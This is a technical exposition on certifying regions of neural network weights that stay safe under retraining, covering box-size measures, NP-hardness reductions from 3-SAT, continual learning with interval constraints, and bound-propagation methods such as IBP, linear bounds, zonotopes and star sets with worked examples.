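| 0.775 to 1.225 | 0.775 to 1.225 | 0.202 | −1.60 | 0.90 | 0.601 to 1.5 |
| 0.707 to 1.5 | 0.707 to 1 | 0.232 | −1.46 | 1.09 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 (fixed) | 0 | −∞ | 1.00 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

A box's volume is the product of its interval widths, so freezing a single weight, which gives its interval zero width, makes the volume zero and its logarithm minus infinity, however wide the other intervals are. Volume therefore cannot distinguish a box with one frozen weight from a box with half the network frozen, or from the single point {θ}. A user who freezes some weights on purpose can avoid this by measuring volume only over the weights that can move.

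The sum of widths still works when some weights are frozen, but maximising it can lead to freezing weights. Among boxes centred on (1, 1), the line segment in the last row has the greatest sum. If the box doesn't have to contain the current network, the sum has no maximum in this example. When w₂ is fixed at 0.5/L and w₁ runs from L to 3L, every output lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the width 2L can be arbitrarily large.

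Measuring a box by its volume discourages freezing any weight completely but allows a weight to be nearly frozen. If one interval narrows by a factor of a million, widening 145 others by 10% each restores the volume. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, a box can therefore have a large volume even though the few weights that a new task needs can hardly move.

Rescaling also affects how boxes around different networks compare. In the digit classifier, 785 weights and biases enter each unit of the first hidden layer and 400 weights leave it. Doubling one unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights gives the same function, but multiplies the volume of every corresponding box by 2³⁸⁵, or about 10¹¹⁶. Volume can rank boxes around one fixed set of weights, but a larger box around another set does not mean the other network is more adaptable.

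### Size and later learning

A larger region T* is sure to help later learning only if it contains the smaller region T. If some network in T computes a function that no network in T* computes, the labels for a later task could be that network's outputs on new inputs. T would then contain a perfect fit for the task and T* would not, even if T* had a far larger volume.

The boxes in the table show that a larger box can be less useful for later learning. Suppose a new task requires an output of 0.55 at x = 1. The line segment has zero area but contains an exact solution, (0.55, 1), while every network in the centred square, which has area 0.202, outputs at least 0.601. For this network, only the range of the product w₁w₂ matters to later learning, and the segment covers the entire safe range. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues similarly found in practice that the boxes that served a second task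 best appeared early in the search, while the measured size was still growing.

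## Why the largest region is hard to compute

A largest region can exist and still take too long to find. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the exact computation intractable before introducing an approximation, but they do not derive this from a problem known to be hard. A proof is not difficult, and it starts with the smaller task of checking whether one given box is safe.

### Checking a single box

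Complexity theory is the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved it.

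The classic NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes all its clauses true. Each clause has a form such as "A or B or not C". One can prove that another problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate any such formula into an instance of that problem, which is called a reduction.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied this method to ReLU networks. They concluded that, given linear limits on a network's inputs and outputs, deciding whether any permitted input leads to a permitted output is NP-complete. The conclusion is right, but in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in both halves of the proof. To force each input x to lie close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues had the network compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and required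 the result to lie between 0 and ε. But every x from 0 to 1 passes this test; at x = 0.5, for example, the result is 0. The other half of the proof uses a permitted input as the short proof of a "yes" without showing that such an input can be written in few digits.

Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves. Their short proof of a "yes" lists whether each ReLU passes its input through or outputs zero. With this pattern fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming (optimising a linear function under linear constraints) settles the rest in polynomial time. The difficulty is therefore in choosing the pattern, since a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

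For the hardness half, they also found a very simple network that is hard to analyse. It has one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables it computes

N(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ(x))

where each input xᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and stands for one variable. The number sⱼ(x) adds up the three terms of clause j, counting xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. Two ReLUs are enough to compute |xᵢ − ½|. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the penalty for a clause is then zero only if the clause is true. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution.

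The paper's example is the formula (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D). Setting B and D to true and A and C to false satisfies it, and the corresponding input (0, 1, 0, 1) gives an output of 2, which is n/2. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) violates the first clause and gives an output of 1.

If a formula has no solution and each clause has three different variables, the output is at most n/2 − 1. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a point where some clause is false. At the original point, that clause's sum sⱼ can exceed zero by at most the total amount of rounding in its three inputs, and that rounding lowers the first sum by just as much. The output is therefore at least 1 below n/2.

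### From inputs to weights

In a certified region, the inputs are fixed and the weights vary, so the theorem does not apply directly. Adding a layer of n units in front of the network and using x = 0 as the only data point makes it apply. The new layer's weights then have no effect, and its units output max(0, bᵢ), where bᵢ are their biases. If each of these biases ranges from 0 to 1 and every other weight has an interval of zero width, the new network produces exactly the same outputs over this box of weights as the old one did over its box of inputs.

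This becomes a specification if the network chooses between two classes. Class A has the score N(b), class B has the constant score n/2 − ½, and B is the correct answer. If the formula has no solution, class A never scores above n/2 − 1, so every network in the box answers correctly. If it has a solution, some network in the box gives class A a score of n/2 and answers incorrectly. The worst error rate on this one-point dataset is therefore either 0% or 100%, and determining which it is would solve 3-SAT. An estimate accurate to within 49 percentage points would be enough. The network with every bias at ½ gives class A a score of 0 and answers correctly, so the box surrounds a safe network, as a certified region must.

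The result also holds if the other weights have very narrow intervals instead of zero-width ones, because the two cases differ by a full unit in the score of class A.

The proof that the problem over inputs is in NP does not easily extend to boxes of weights. When weights in successive layers vary, the output contains products of weights, such as w₁w₂ in the two-weight example. Fixing the pattern of active ReLUs then leaves polynomial inequalities, which linear programming cannot solve. Checking a general box of weights is at least as hard as the problem over inputs, and could be harder.

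The problem can remain hard even when only a few weights move. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a network with d inputs, one hidden layer and no biases ever has a positive output. It shows that no algorithm can solve this problem in time ρ(d) · N^o(d) if the exponential time hypothesis holds (roughly, that 3-SAT takes exponential time). Here N is the length of the description, ρ is any function and o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so searching inputs between −1 and 1 is enough. The reduction to biases, with the ranges shifted to start at zero, then gives the same result for a box in which only d biases move.

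These are all worst-case results, and many practical instances are easier. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs and found that it had to consider both pieces for far fewer than 300 of them. But the time rose steeply with the size of the region. For one input, the solver took 6 seconds to prove that changing each coordinate by up to 0.01 never altered the network's decision. It took 1,331 seconds for changes of up to 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for changes of up to 0.1. A specification on an error rate concerns thousands of data points rather than one.

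### Finding the largest region

Even when the proportions of a box are fixed, computing its largest safe scale exactly would also solve 3-SAT. In the network built from a formula, let every bias range over ½ ± r. If the formula has no solution, the box is still safe at r = ½. If it has a solution, the highest score of class A is nr, which overtakes class B at r = ½ − 1/(2n). With 100 variables, the limit on r is 0.495 if the formula has a solution and at least 0.5 if it doesn't. Because these limits can be so close, this argument does not rule out a fast method that comes within a few per cent of the largest scale.

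Any method for checking whether a box is safe can also be used to find the largest safe scale with little extra work, by binary search. Every box inside a safe box is also safe, so each check at the midpoint halves the range of possible scales, and 20 checks narrow it by a factor of about a million. Katz and colleagues propose the same search for regions of inputs.

When the proportions may vary too, one weight's interval can grow at the expense of another's, and a single sequence of halvings no longer finds the best box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write the problem with one maximisation inside another:

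maximise |T(α)| over α, subject to max over θ′ in T(α) of the average score ≤ δ

where α lists the ends of all the intervals, T(α) is the resulting box and |T(α)| is its size. The outer problem asks for a box such that every network in it is safe. To show that one box is unsafe, it is enough to produce a single bad network. To show that no safe box of a given size exists, one would have to produce a bad network for every box of that size. A good candidate box doesn't settle the matter either until someone has proved it safe, which is itself the hard checking problem.

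This nesting suggests extra difficulty but does not prove it, since some nested problems are easy. However, the search is provably at least NP-hard. The weights must already be limited to a finite range to avoid the infinite volumes of the previous section. The proof uses a range in which the n biases vary from 0 to 1 and all other parameters are fixed. The largest safe box fills this range exactly when the whole range is safe, so finding the box also determines whether the range is safe, which is enough to solve 3-SAT.

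The same argument applies to connected regions of any shape. If the range contains a network that gives class A the strictly highest score, it also contains a small surrounding patch of such networks, so the largest safe region has a volume below 1. Otherwise the volume is 1. Restricting the search to boxes therefore does not make the exact problem tractable. The practical method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues is fast because it also replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound and looks only for a locally best box.

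In some cases an algorithm can eventually find the answer. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that an algorithm can decide whether any statement built from linear inequalities, ReLU networks and the phrases "there is" and "for all" is true. If only the first-layer biases vary, one such statement is "there is a box around the current biases, with widths adding up to at least c, in which every network keeps its output below the limit". The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes. It also doesn't cover measuring a box by its volume, because that requires multiplying widths, or boxes in which the weights of successive layers vary together.

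Most arbitrary regions also have no finite description that a computer could store. The largest region by inclusion, the connected component of the safe set containing θ, has a short description, but it is of little use. Testing whether an updated network belongs to the component requires running the network on the old data and then finding a safe path to it from θ.

Deciding whether a set is connected can itself be hard, even when the set is made of flat pieces. Theobald's *On the frontiers of polynomial computations in tropical geometry* shows this for intersections of tropical hypersurfaces. A tropical hypersurface is a surface with flat pieces, consisting of the points where two or more of a given list of linear functions tie for the lowest value. Deciding whether the intersection of many such surfaces is connected is co-NP-hard, so recognising the disconnected cases is NP-hard. The theorem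 does not concern the safe sets of networks.

### Several tasks

A model that learns several tasks needs weights that are safe for all of them. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) describe each task by the set of weights that meet a pass-or-fail criterion on it. If the criterion is an average loss below a limit, this set is the task's safe set. They call an algorithm optimal if, after every task, it returns weights that lie in every safe set so far.

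Knoblauch and colleagues prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the possible safe sets, or their finite intersections, include all polytopes or all tropical hypersurfaces. A polytope is a bounded convex region with flat faces, such as a cube. The proof uses the fact that an algorithm that can find a point in the intersection of two sets can also decide whether the sets meet. They rely on earlier work in geometry for the claim that this decision is NP-complete.

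Taken literally, the definition of optimality is too strong for the theorem, because two polytopes may have no point in common, and then no algorithm can return weights in both. The theorem makes sense if the algorithm must find a common point only when one exists.

The half about polytopes has a more serious flaw. Knoblauch and colleagues cite Tiwary (2008). *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* proves that listing all the corners or faces of an intersection can be hard. Deciding whether two polytopes meet is much easier. If both are given by linear inequalities, linear programming on the combined inequalities either finds a common point or shows that there is none.

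Knoblauch and colleagues' main illustration is a linear model that must predict every example to within ε. Each example (x, y) gives two inequalities, y − θ·x ≤ ε and y − θ·x ≥ −ε, so each task's safe set is an intersection of half-spaces. Linear programming solves this problem in polynomial time, however many tasks there are, so the illustration does not support their claim that even very simple models lead to NP-hard problems.

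The part about tropical hypersurfaces is better supported. Theobald proved that deciding whether they have a common point is NP-complete when the number of hypersurfaces is part of the input. If that number is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so it is hard only when the number of tasks can grow. But Knoblauch and colleagues do not give a network and a criterion whose safe sets include all these hypersurfaces.

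For ReLU networks with some frozen weights, one can reach the same conclusion by splitting the network of Sälzer and Lange into two tasks. One output computes Σᵢ |bᵢ − ½| and another computes the total penalty for false clauses, with each bias again between 0 and 1. The first task requires the sum to be at least n/2, which holds whenever every bias is 0 or 1. The second requires a penalty of zero, which holds when every bias is ½. Each task is easy to satisfy alone, but the weights that are safe for both are exactly the solutions of the formula.

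Knoblauch and colleagues also argue that an optimal algorithm needs what they call perfect memory. They group weights that no possible task can distinguish, and show that, under some conditions, the algorithm must retain at least one member of every group still safe for all past tasks. Otherwise, later tasks might leave a discarded group as the only solution. A box stores only two numbers per weight, however many tasks came before, so in general it cannot retain a member of every safe group.

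*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) starts from the NP-hardness theorem and proposes boxes as a solution. In its method, InterContiNet, each task gets a box inside the boxes of all earlier tasks. The paper claims that this reduces the NP-hard problem "back to polynomial time".

Intersecting boxes is certainly fast. If one task allows a weight to range from 0.2 to 0.9 and another from 0.5 to 1.4, both allow 0.5 to 0.9, and a computer can repeat this comparison for every weight. The intersection is never empty if each new box contains the current weights and these lie in all the earlier boxes. (The paper remarks that convex polytopes would also be easy to intersect, which is correct but contradicts half of the theorem it relies on.)

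InterContiNet, however, solves a restricted problem and leaves the original one as hard as before. In the two-weight example, let the box for the old task allow both weights to range from 0.8 to 1.2, and suppose that a new task requires w₁ to be at least 2. The network (2, 0.5) is safe for both tasks, since the product of its weights is 1, but it lies outside the box. A failed search inside the box therefore does not show that the tasks are incompatible. The paper acknowledges that the method gives up safe networks outside the box. The method also replaces the exact check of a box with an upper bound on the loss, and training is not guaranteed to find the best network inside the box.

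### Moving only the last layer

One useful case is tractable without any approximation. Suppose that only the last layer may change and that every example in the dataset must stay correctly classified. The earlier layers then turn example i into a fixed list of numbers hᵢ, its features, which are never negative if they come from ReLUs. Class c gets the score w_c·hᵢ, where w_c holds the weights of that class and the bias counts as a weight on an extra feature equal to 1. If y is the correct class, the example is correct with a margin m > 0 when

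w_y·hᵢ − w_c·hᵢ ≥ m for every other class c

These conditions are linear in the weights. In a box with lower ends l and upper ends u, the left side is smallest when the correct class has its lowest weights and the rival its highest. The largest box around the current last-layer weights θ therefore solves

maximise Σₖ log(uₖ − lₖ)

subject to l_y·hᵢ − u_c·hᵢ ≥ m for every example i and every wrong class c, and l ≤ θ ≤ u

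where k runs over the weights. If features can be negative, the two ends swap places in the corresponding terms. A weight whose feature is zero on every example again needs a separate limit.

This is a convex program because the sum of logarithms is concave and the constraints are linear. Every local maximum is therefore global, and algorithms can get as close to it as desired in polynomial time. For the digit classifier with 400 units in its last hidden layer, ten classes and 60,000 examples, the program has 8,020 unknowns and 540,000 margin constraints. All the largest boxes have the same widths, unlike in the two-weight example.

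For example, suppose a classifier with two weights computes the score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, which must be at least 1 on the input (2, 1) and at most −1 on the input (1, 2). The current weights (2, −2) give scores of 2 and −2. A box with lower bounds l and upper bounds u meets these requirements if 2l₁ + l₂ ≥ 1 and u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ −1. The largest such box containing the current weights lets w₁ range from 2 to 3 and w₂ from −3 to −2. It has an area of 1, with the current weights at one corner. The largest box centred on the current weights has half-widths of ⅓ and an area of 4/9.

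The problem becomes hard again if networks may get 5% of the examples wrong. One could choose in advance which examples to allow errors on and solve a convex program for the rest, but there are 75,287,520 ways to choose five examples from 100. Even the best choice may not give the largest safe box, because different networks in a box may fail on different examples.

Merely checking a box is now NP-hard, although the classifier is linear. A reduction from 3-SAT shows why. Give each variable a weight between −1 and 1, where positive means true and negative means false, and let the correct answer on every example be a score below zero. For each variable, include one example with the score wᵢ − ½ and another with the score −wᵢ − ½. No network fails on both, and a network fails on one of them only if wᵢ is at least ½ away from zero. For each clause, include an example whose score is 1.25 plus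 the clause's three weights, with the sign reversed for negated variables. (A frozen weight of 1 on an extra feature supplies the constants, and features may be negative here.)

Suppose the formula has n variables and m clauses. If it has a solution, setting the weights to ±1 accordingly makes the network fail on one example per variable and on every clause example, which is n + m examples in total. Conversely, if a network in the box fails on n + m examples, all its weights are at least ½ away from zero. A false clause would then score at most 1.25 − 1.5 = −0.25 and would not count as a failure, so every clause must be true. Therefore, some network in the box makes n + m mistakes exactly when the formula has a solution. Padding the dataset with examples that every network gets right makes n + m mistakes just over 5% of the total.

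A quick alternative is to count every example that at least one network in the box gets wrong. No network in the box can make more mistakes than this, so the count is a sound upper bound, but it can be too high. In the dataset built from a formula, it includes both examples for each variable, although no network gets both wrong.

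## Bounding a network's output over a box of weights

Checking a box exactly is NP-hard, so practical methods compute limits that the network's outputs cannot cross for any weights in the box. If an example passes even at these limits, every network in the box gets it right. The limits can be wider than the true range of outputs, so an example can fail this check even when every network in the box gets it right.

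### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes one data point through the network and carries out each layer's usual steps on intervals, which gives an interval for every value along the way.

Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. This is because, with one factor fixed, the product changes linearly with the other, so its extremes lie at the ends of the intervals. For example, if a weight w lies in [−0.5, 1] and an incoming value z lies in [2, 3], the four products are −1, −1.5, 2 and 3, so wz lies in [−1.5, 3]. The minimum here comes from the lower end of w and the upper end of z, because w can be negative. Wicker and colleagues use this rule to bound their networks.

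Comparing four products for every weight is slow on graphics processors, which are built for multiplying whole matrices. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead use a formula from the mathematician Siegfried Rump, which describes each interval by its centre and its radius (half its width). If matrix A has centres A_μ and radii A_r, and B has centres B_μ and radii B_r, then the product AB lies in

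A_μB_μ ± (|A_μ|B_r + A_r|B_μ| + A_rB_r)

In the example, the centres are 0.25 and 2.5 and the radii are 0.75 and 0.5. The formula gives 0.625 ± 2.375, or [−1.75, 3], which is slightly wider than the interval from the corner products. The extra width is at most twice the product of the two radii. It is zero if either factor is a single number, as in the first layer, where the inputs are fixed.

The formula needs four matrix products where an ordinary layer needs one, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate that IBP takes no more computation than about four ordinary forward passes. Grouping the last two terms as A_r(|B_μ| + B_r) saves one product, and *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* reports about three times the computation of a single pass. After a ReLU, incoming values are never negative, so the corner rule also needs only four matrix products. ReLU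 networks can therefore avoid the small excess in Rump's formula with no more matrix products than its ungrouped form uses.

Activation functions such as the ReLU and tanh never decrease, so IBP applies them to both ends of an interval. For example, a ReLU turns [−0.5, 0.1] into [0, 0.1]. This doesn't work for GELU, an activation function common in language models, which falls to a minimum of about −0.17 near an input of −0.75 and then rises. On the interval [−3, 0], its values at the two ends are −0.004 and 0, so using only the ends would miss the minimum and make the bound unsound. The bound must therefore include the minimum whenever the input interval contains the point where it occurs.

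At the last layer, IBP gives an interval for each class's score. The worst case for accuracy is the lowest score for the right class and the highest score for every other class. If the right class still scores highest, every network in the box classifies the example correctly. The fraction of examples that fail this test is an upper bound on the error rate of every network in the box. The same worst-case scores also give upper bounds on smoother measures, such as the cross-entropy loss used in training.

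### A worked example

This example uses a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, two classes, A and B, and no biases. The input is (2, 1) and the correct class is A. The first hidden unit has weights (1, −1) and the second has (−1, 1.8). The output for class A has weights (1, 1) on the hidden units, and the output for class B has weights (0, 1). Each of the eight weights can move by up to 0.1 in either direction.

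Each weight entering a hidden unit adds its radius times the size of its input to the radius of the unit's interval, so before the ReLU both units' intervals have a radius of 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. The table lists the intervals from there on.

| Value | At the current weights | Over the box |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, before ReLU | 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Second hidden unit, before ReLU | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.1 |
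| First hidden unit, after ReLU | 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Second hidden unit, after ReLU | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Score of class A | 1 | 0.63 to 1.54 |
| Score of class B | 0 | −0.13 to 0.24 |

For instance, the lowest score for A is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.63, and the highest for B is 0.1 × 1.3 + 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.24. A's score is at least 0.39 higher than B's, so IBP certifies the example for the whole box.

If each weight may move by 0.2, the lowest score for A falls to 0.32 and the highest for B rises to 0.80, so IBP no longer certifies the example. Yet every network in this larger box answers correctly, and A's smallest lead among them is 0.08. IBP certifies movements of up to about 0.146 per weight, but the true limit is about 0.217. With eight weights, the largest cube IBP certifies has about 4% of the volume of the largest safe cube.

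### Lost dependence

The loss comes from the first hidden unit, h₁, and to a smaller extent from the second. In the larger box, A's lowest score requires h₁ = 0.4 and B's highest requires h₁ = 1.6, but no network has both. IBP stores an interval for each value but doesn't record how the values depend on one another. In the simplest case, a network copies a hidden value that lies in [0.8, 1.2] and subtracts the copy from the original. The result is always 0, but IBP gives [−0.4, 0.4].

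Wicker and colleagues tighten the bound at the last layer by bounding the difference between two scores directly. In the example with movements of 0.2, h₁ has a weight between 0.6 and 1.4 in the lead of A over B, and the second hidden unit has a weight between −0.4 and 0.4. The hidden values lie in [0.4, 1.6] and [0, 0.4], so the lead is at least 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is the true minimum.

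For a fixed input, each hidden unit in a fully connected layer has its own weights, so the units can reach their extremes independently. With one hidden layer, bounding the differences by corner products is therefore exact for every example. (The hardness proof in the previous section needed a second hidden layer.) A convolutional layer uses the same weights at many positions of an image, so its units do not vary independently, and the bound ignores the dependence between them from the first layer.

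For a single linear layer, even the plain bound is exact for each example. Every class has its own weights, so a single network in the box gives the right class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest.

### Depth and width

In deeper networks the overestimates multiply. Suppose two hidden units hold values u and v, each known to within r. The next layer computes u + v and u − v, and the layer after that adds and subtracts these results to give 2u and 2v. (Biases can keep all the values positive, so that the ReLUs change nothing.) The true uncertainty in each final value is 2r. IBP assigns 2r to each value in the middle layer and therefore 4r to each final value, which is twice the true uncertainty. Each further pair of such layers doubles the overestimate, so after ten layers the IBP bound is 32 times the true uncertainty.

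Wider layers make the overestimate worse. With 16 units per layer, some arrangements of plus and minus signs cause an overestimate by a factor of 16 for each pair of layers, or 4,096 for the three pairs in a six-layer network. Trained networks are not built to be this unfavourable, but overestimates arise in them by the same mechanism.

An interval on a weight passes through every layer after it, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect certified boxes to be much wider in late layers than in early ones. They warn that the early layers of a deep network may become effectively frozen.

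Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) show in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* how steep the decline can be, even with bounds tighter than IBP. For a ten-layer digit classifier, they certified changes of up to 0.0083 per weight in the last layer, 0.0003 in the ninth, 0.000026 in the eighth and 0.000002 in the seventh, which is about 4,000 times smaller than in the last layer.

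Part of this decline may be real, since a change in an early layer affects everything after it. The team compared the certified limits with a known attack that alters weights to make the network get chosen images wrong. The attack's largest change to a single weight was 0.073 in the last layer and 0.042 in the seventh, less than a twofold difference. This suggests that much of the decline comes from looseness in the certified limits, but it doesn't prove it, because the attack also had to keep other images correct and may have used larger changes than an error on one image requires.

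### Averaging worst cases

A specification limits the average over a dataset, but IBP takes the worst case over networks separately for each example. For instance, a dataset might have two examples, with a bias shift d between −0.3 and 0.3 as the only difference between networks. The right class leads by 0.2 + d on one example and by 0.2 − d on the other. The first example fails at d = −0.3 and the second at d = 0.3, so IBP counts both as possible errors and can guarantee only 0% accuracy. But the two leads always add up to 0.4, so at least one is positive and the accuracy is at least 50% for every value of d.

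In its proof, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* explicitly uses the fact that the worst average loss of any network in the box is at most the average of each example's worst loss over the box. The two are equal only if a single network has the worst loss on every example.

Splitting the box can recover the lost precision. The second example always passes when d is between −0.3 and 0, and the first always passes when d is between 0 and 0.3. IBP then guarantees 50% on each half, and therefore on the whole box. But splitting the intervals of k weights in half produces 2ᵏ boxes, so this is practical for only a handful of weights.

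If only the last layer's weights can vary, the bound for each example is exact, so all the pessimism comes from averaging. Removing that pessimism entirely is still NP-hard, as the previous section showed.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation (LBP) replaces each interval with two linear functions, a lower bound and an upper bound on the value. These functions keep the weights and hidden values as variables, so terms that appear twice can cancel before LBP substitutes numbers.

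Bounding the ReLU requires a straight line above it and another below. If its input t lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then max(0, t) is at most u(t − l)/(u − l), the line joining the end points of the graph. For the lower line, Weng and colleagues use ut/(u − l), which has the same slope and passes through the origin.

Multiplying a moving weight by a moving value is the extra difficulty that verification over inputs does not have, and Wicker and colleagues handle it with McCormick's inequalities. For w in [w_L, w_U] and z in [z_L, z_U], these are

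wz ≥ w_L z + w z_L − w_L z_L

wz ≤ w_U z + w z_L − w_U z_L

The lower bound follows from (w − w_L)(z − z_L) ≥ 0, since neither factor can be negative, and the upper bound from (w_U − w)(z − z_L) ≥ 0.

In the worked example with movements of 0.2, class A gives h₁ a weight w_A in [0.8, 1.2] and class B gives it a weight w_B in [−0.2, 0.2]. Since h₁ lies in [0.4, 1.6], the inequalities give

w_A h₁ ≥ 0.8h₁ + 0.4w_A − 0.32

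w_B h₁ ≤ 0.2h₁ + 0.4w_B − 0.08

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.6h₁ + 0.4(w_A − w_B) − 0.24, whose lowest value over the box is 0.24. IBP bounds the two products separately, so its bounds allow both to equal 0.32, and this unit adds nothing to A's guaranteed lead. The second hidden unit lowers the lead by at most 0.16 under LBP and at most 0.48 under IBP. LBP therefore guarantees A a total lead of at least 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08 and certifies the box that IBP rejected.

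LBP isn't always tighter. For t between −0.8 and 0.4, its lower line for the ReLU falls to −0.27, although a ReLU's output is never negative. A program can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one at each unit.

Wicker and colleagues compared the two methods on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with one hidden layer of 512 units, using each to compute their lower bound on the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe. One of the four requirements, property 2, was that the network always advise a steep climb in certain encounters. For this property, IBP certified a probability of 0.9701 in 117 seconds. LBP took 628 seconds and certified 0.9867, cutting the uncertified probability by more than half. For two easier requirements, LBP took longer but both methods reached 0.9999.

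In this experiment, the inputs varied along with the weights. All the hidden units share the inputs, so IBP lost dependence that it would have kept for a fixed data point. The comparison therefore doesn't directly measure how much LBP would gain for a certified region, where the data are fixed but the network usually has more layers.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of points of the form

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

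where c is a centre, each vⱼ is a fixed direction and each number αⱼ varies independently within its own interval. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. A box is the special case in which every direction runs along one axis.

Several hidden values can share the same α, which helps when bounding a network. A value in [0.8, 1.2] becomes 1 + 0.2α, with α between −1 and 1, and subtracting a copy of it gives exactly 0. A linear layer with fixed weights transforms the centre and directions without loss, so the additions and subtractions that widened the IBP intervals cause no overestimate here. ReLUs and varying weights in later layers still require approximation, which usually adds new directions to store and carry forward.

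The certified region itself could also be a zonotope. In the earlier two-weight example, f(1) = w₁w₂ must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the largest safe box has an area of about 0.268. The networks with weights (1 + s + t, 1 − s + t), where s is between −0.4 and 0.4 and t is between −0.18 and 0.18, form a tilted rectangle in weight space. Their output is (1 + t)² − s², which ranges from about 0.51 to 1.39, so all of them are safe. The rectangle has an area of 0.576, more than twice that of the best box, because one weight can grow while the other shrinks.

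Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention zonotopes as a possible shape for the region but develop their method only for boxes. One obstacle to using zonotopes is storage. A box for the digit classifier needs 956,820 numbers, whereas a zonotope with as many independent directions as weights would need about 229 billion. Using only a few directions would take far less storage but would confine updates to a low-dimensional slice of weight space.

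### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation, a step that subtracts a mean from each hidden value and divides by a standard deviation. Once training ends, the network takes both numbers from running averages collected over the training data. If somebody later trains the model on new data, these averages shift even if every weight stays inside its interval. Suppose a hidden value lies in [0.8, 1.2], the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the standard deviation drifts to 0.1, the normalised value lies in [8, 12] instead of the [0.8, 1.2] that the certificate assumed.

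*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* concludes that nobody can foresee how the averages will change, so it leaves out batch normalisation. Its experiments on colour photographs use AlexNet, an older and simpler architecture without this step. The paper suggests freezing the averages after the first task, which turns the step into a fixed scaling and shift that IBP handles like any linear layer. It also suggests layer or group normalisation, which compute the mean and spread from the current example alone. This makes a guarantee possible, but the step divides values by a spread computed from those same values, and plain intervals again ignore this dependence.

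### When the region is known in advance

In some applications, engineers know before verification how far the weights may move. Analogue chips, for instance, store each weight only to within a tolerance. The task is then to determine how many examples stay correct for all weights in a given box, rather than to search for a large box.

*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) represents the possible hidden values by star sets, which are zonotopes with optional extra linear constraints on the numbers αⱼ. For a fixed input, the output of the first layer whose weights vary is linear in those weights, so a star set describes it exactly, with one direction per varying weight. If a layer has so many weights that this would need too many directions, the method can combine them into at most one per unit. This loses no precision in a fully connected layer whose weights vary independently.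 In a convolutional layer, each weight affects many units, so combining the directions discards the dependence between those units. If the weights of a later layer also vary, the output contains products of the two layers' variables, which the method overestimates.

The team allowed every weight in one layer to move by a set percentage of that layer's range (the difference between its largest and smallest weights). Their fully connected digit classifier has five hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 units. The table compares their results with the linear bounds of Weng and colleagues, which do not cover convolutional layers in this comparison.

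| Network | Layer that moves | Movement, % of range | Certified with star sets | Certified with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected digit classifier | first, 802,816 weights | 0.03 | 189 of 200 images | 52 of 200 images |
| Convolutional digit classifier | first convolutional, 72 weights | 0.5 | 20 of 20 images | – |
| Convolutional digit classifier | fifth convolutional, 73,728 weights | about 0.03 | 20 of 20 images | – |
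| VGG19, a large photograph classifier | first fully connected, about 103 million weights | 0.01 | 15 of 20 images | 8 of 20 images |

The original network classified all the images correctly. The first row can be read as a certified region in the sense used so far. Every network in that box classifies the same 189 images correctly, so its error rate on the 200 is at most 5.5%. The box is narrow, though. If the weights ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, each could move by only 0.0003. The weights in the other layers are fixed.

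The drop between the first and fifth convolutional layers is an exception, since later layers usually tolerate more. Zubair and colleagues attribute it mainly to combining directions, which they did from the third convolutional layer on to save memory.

The gap between the methods was even wider when the weights of two layers in the fully connected network varied together. For some perturbations of the third and fourth layers, star sets certified all 200 images and the linear bounds certified none. Weng and colleagues use linear bounds when one layer varies but interval propagation to combine several, which probably explains much of this failure. Zubair and colleagues reimplemented the older method because its code was unavailable, so the comparison depends on how faithful their version is.

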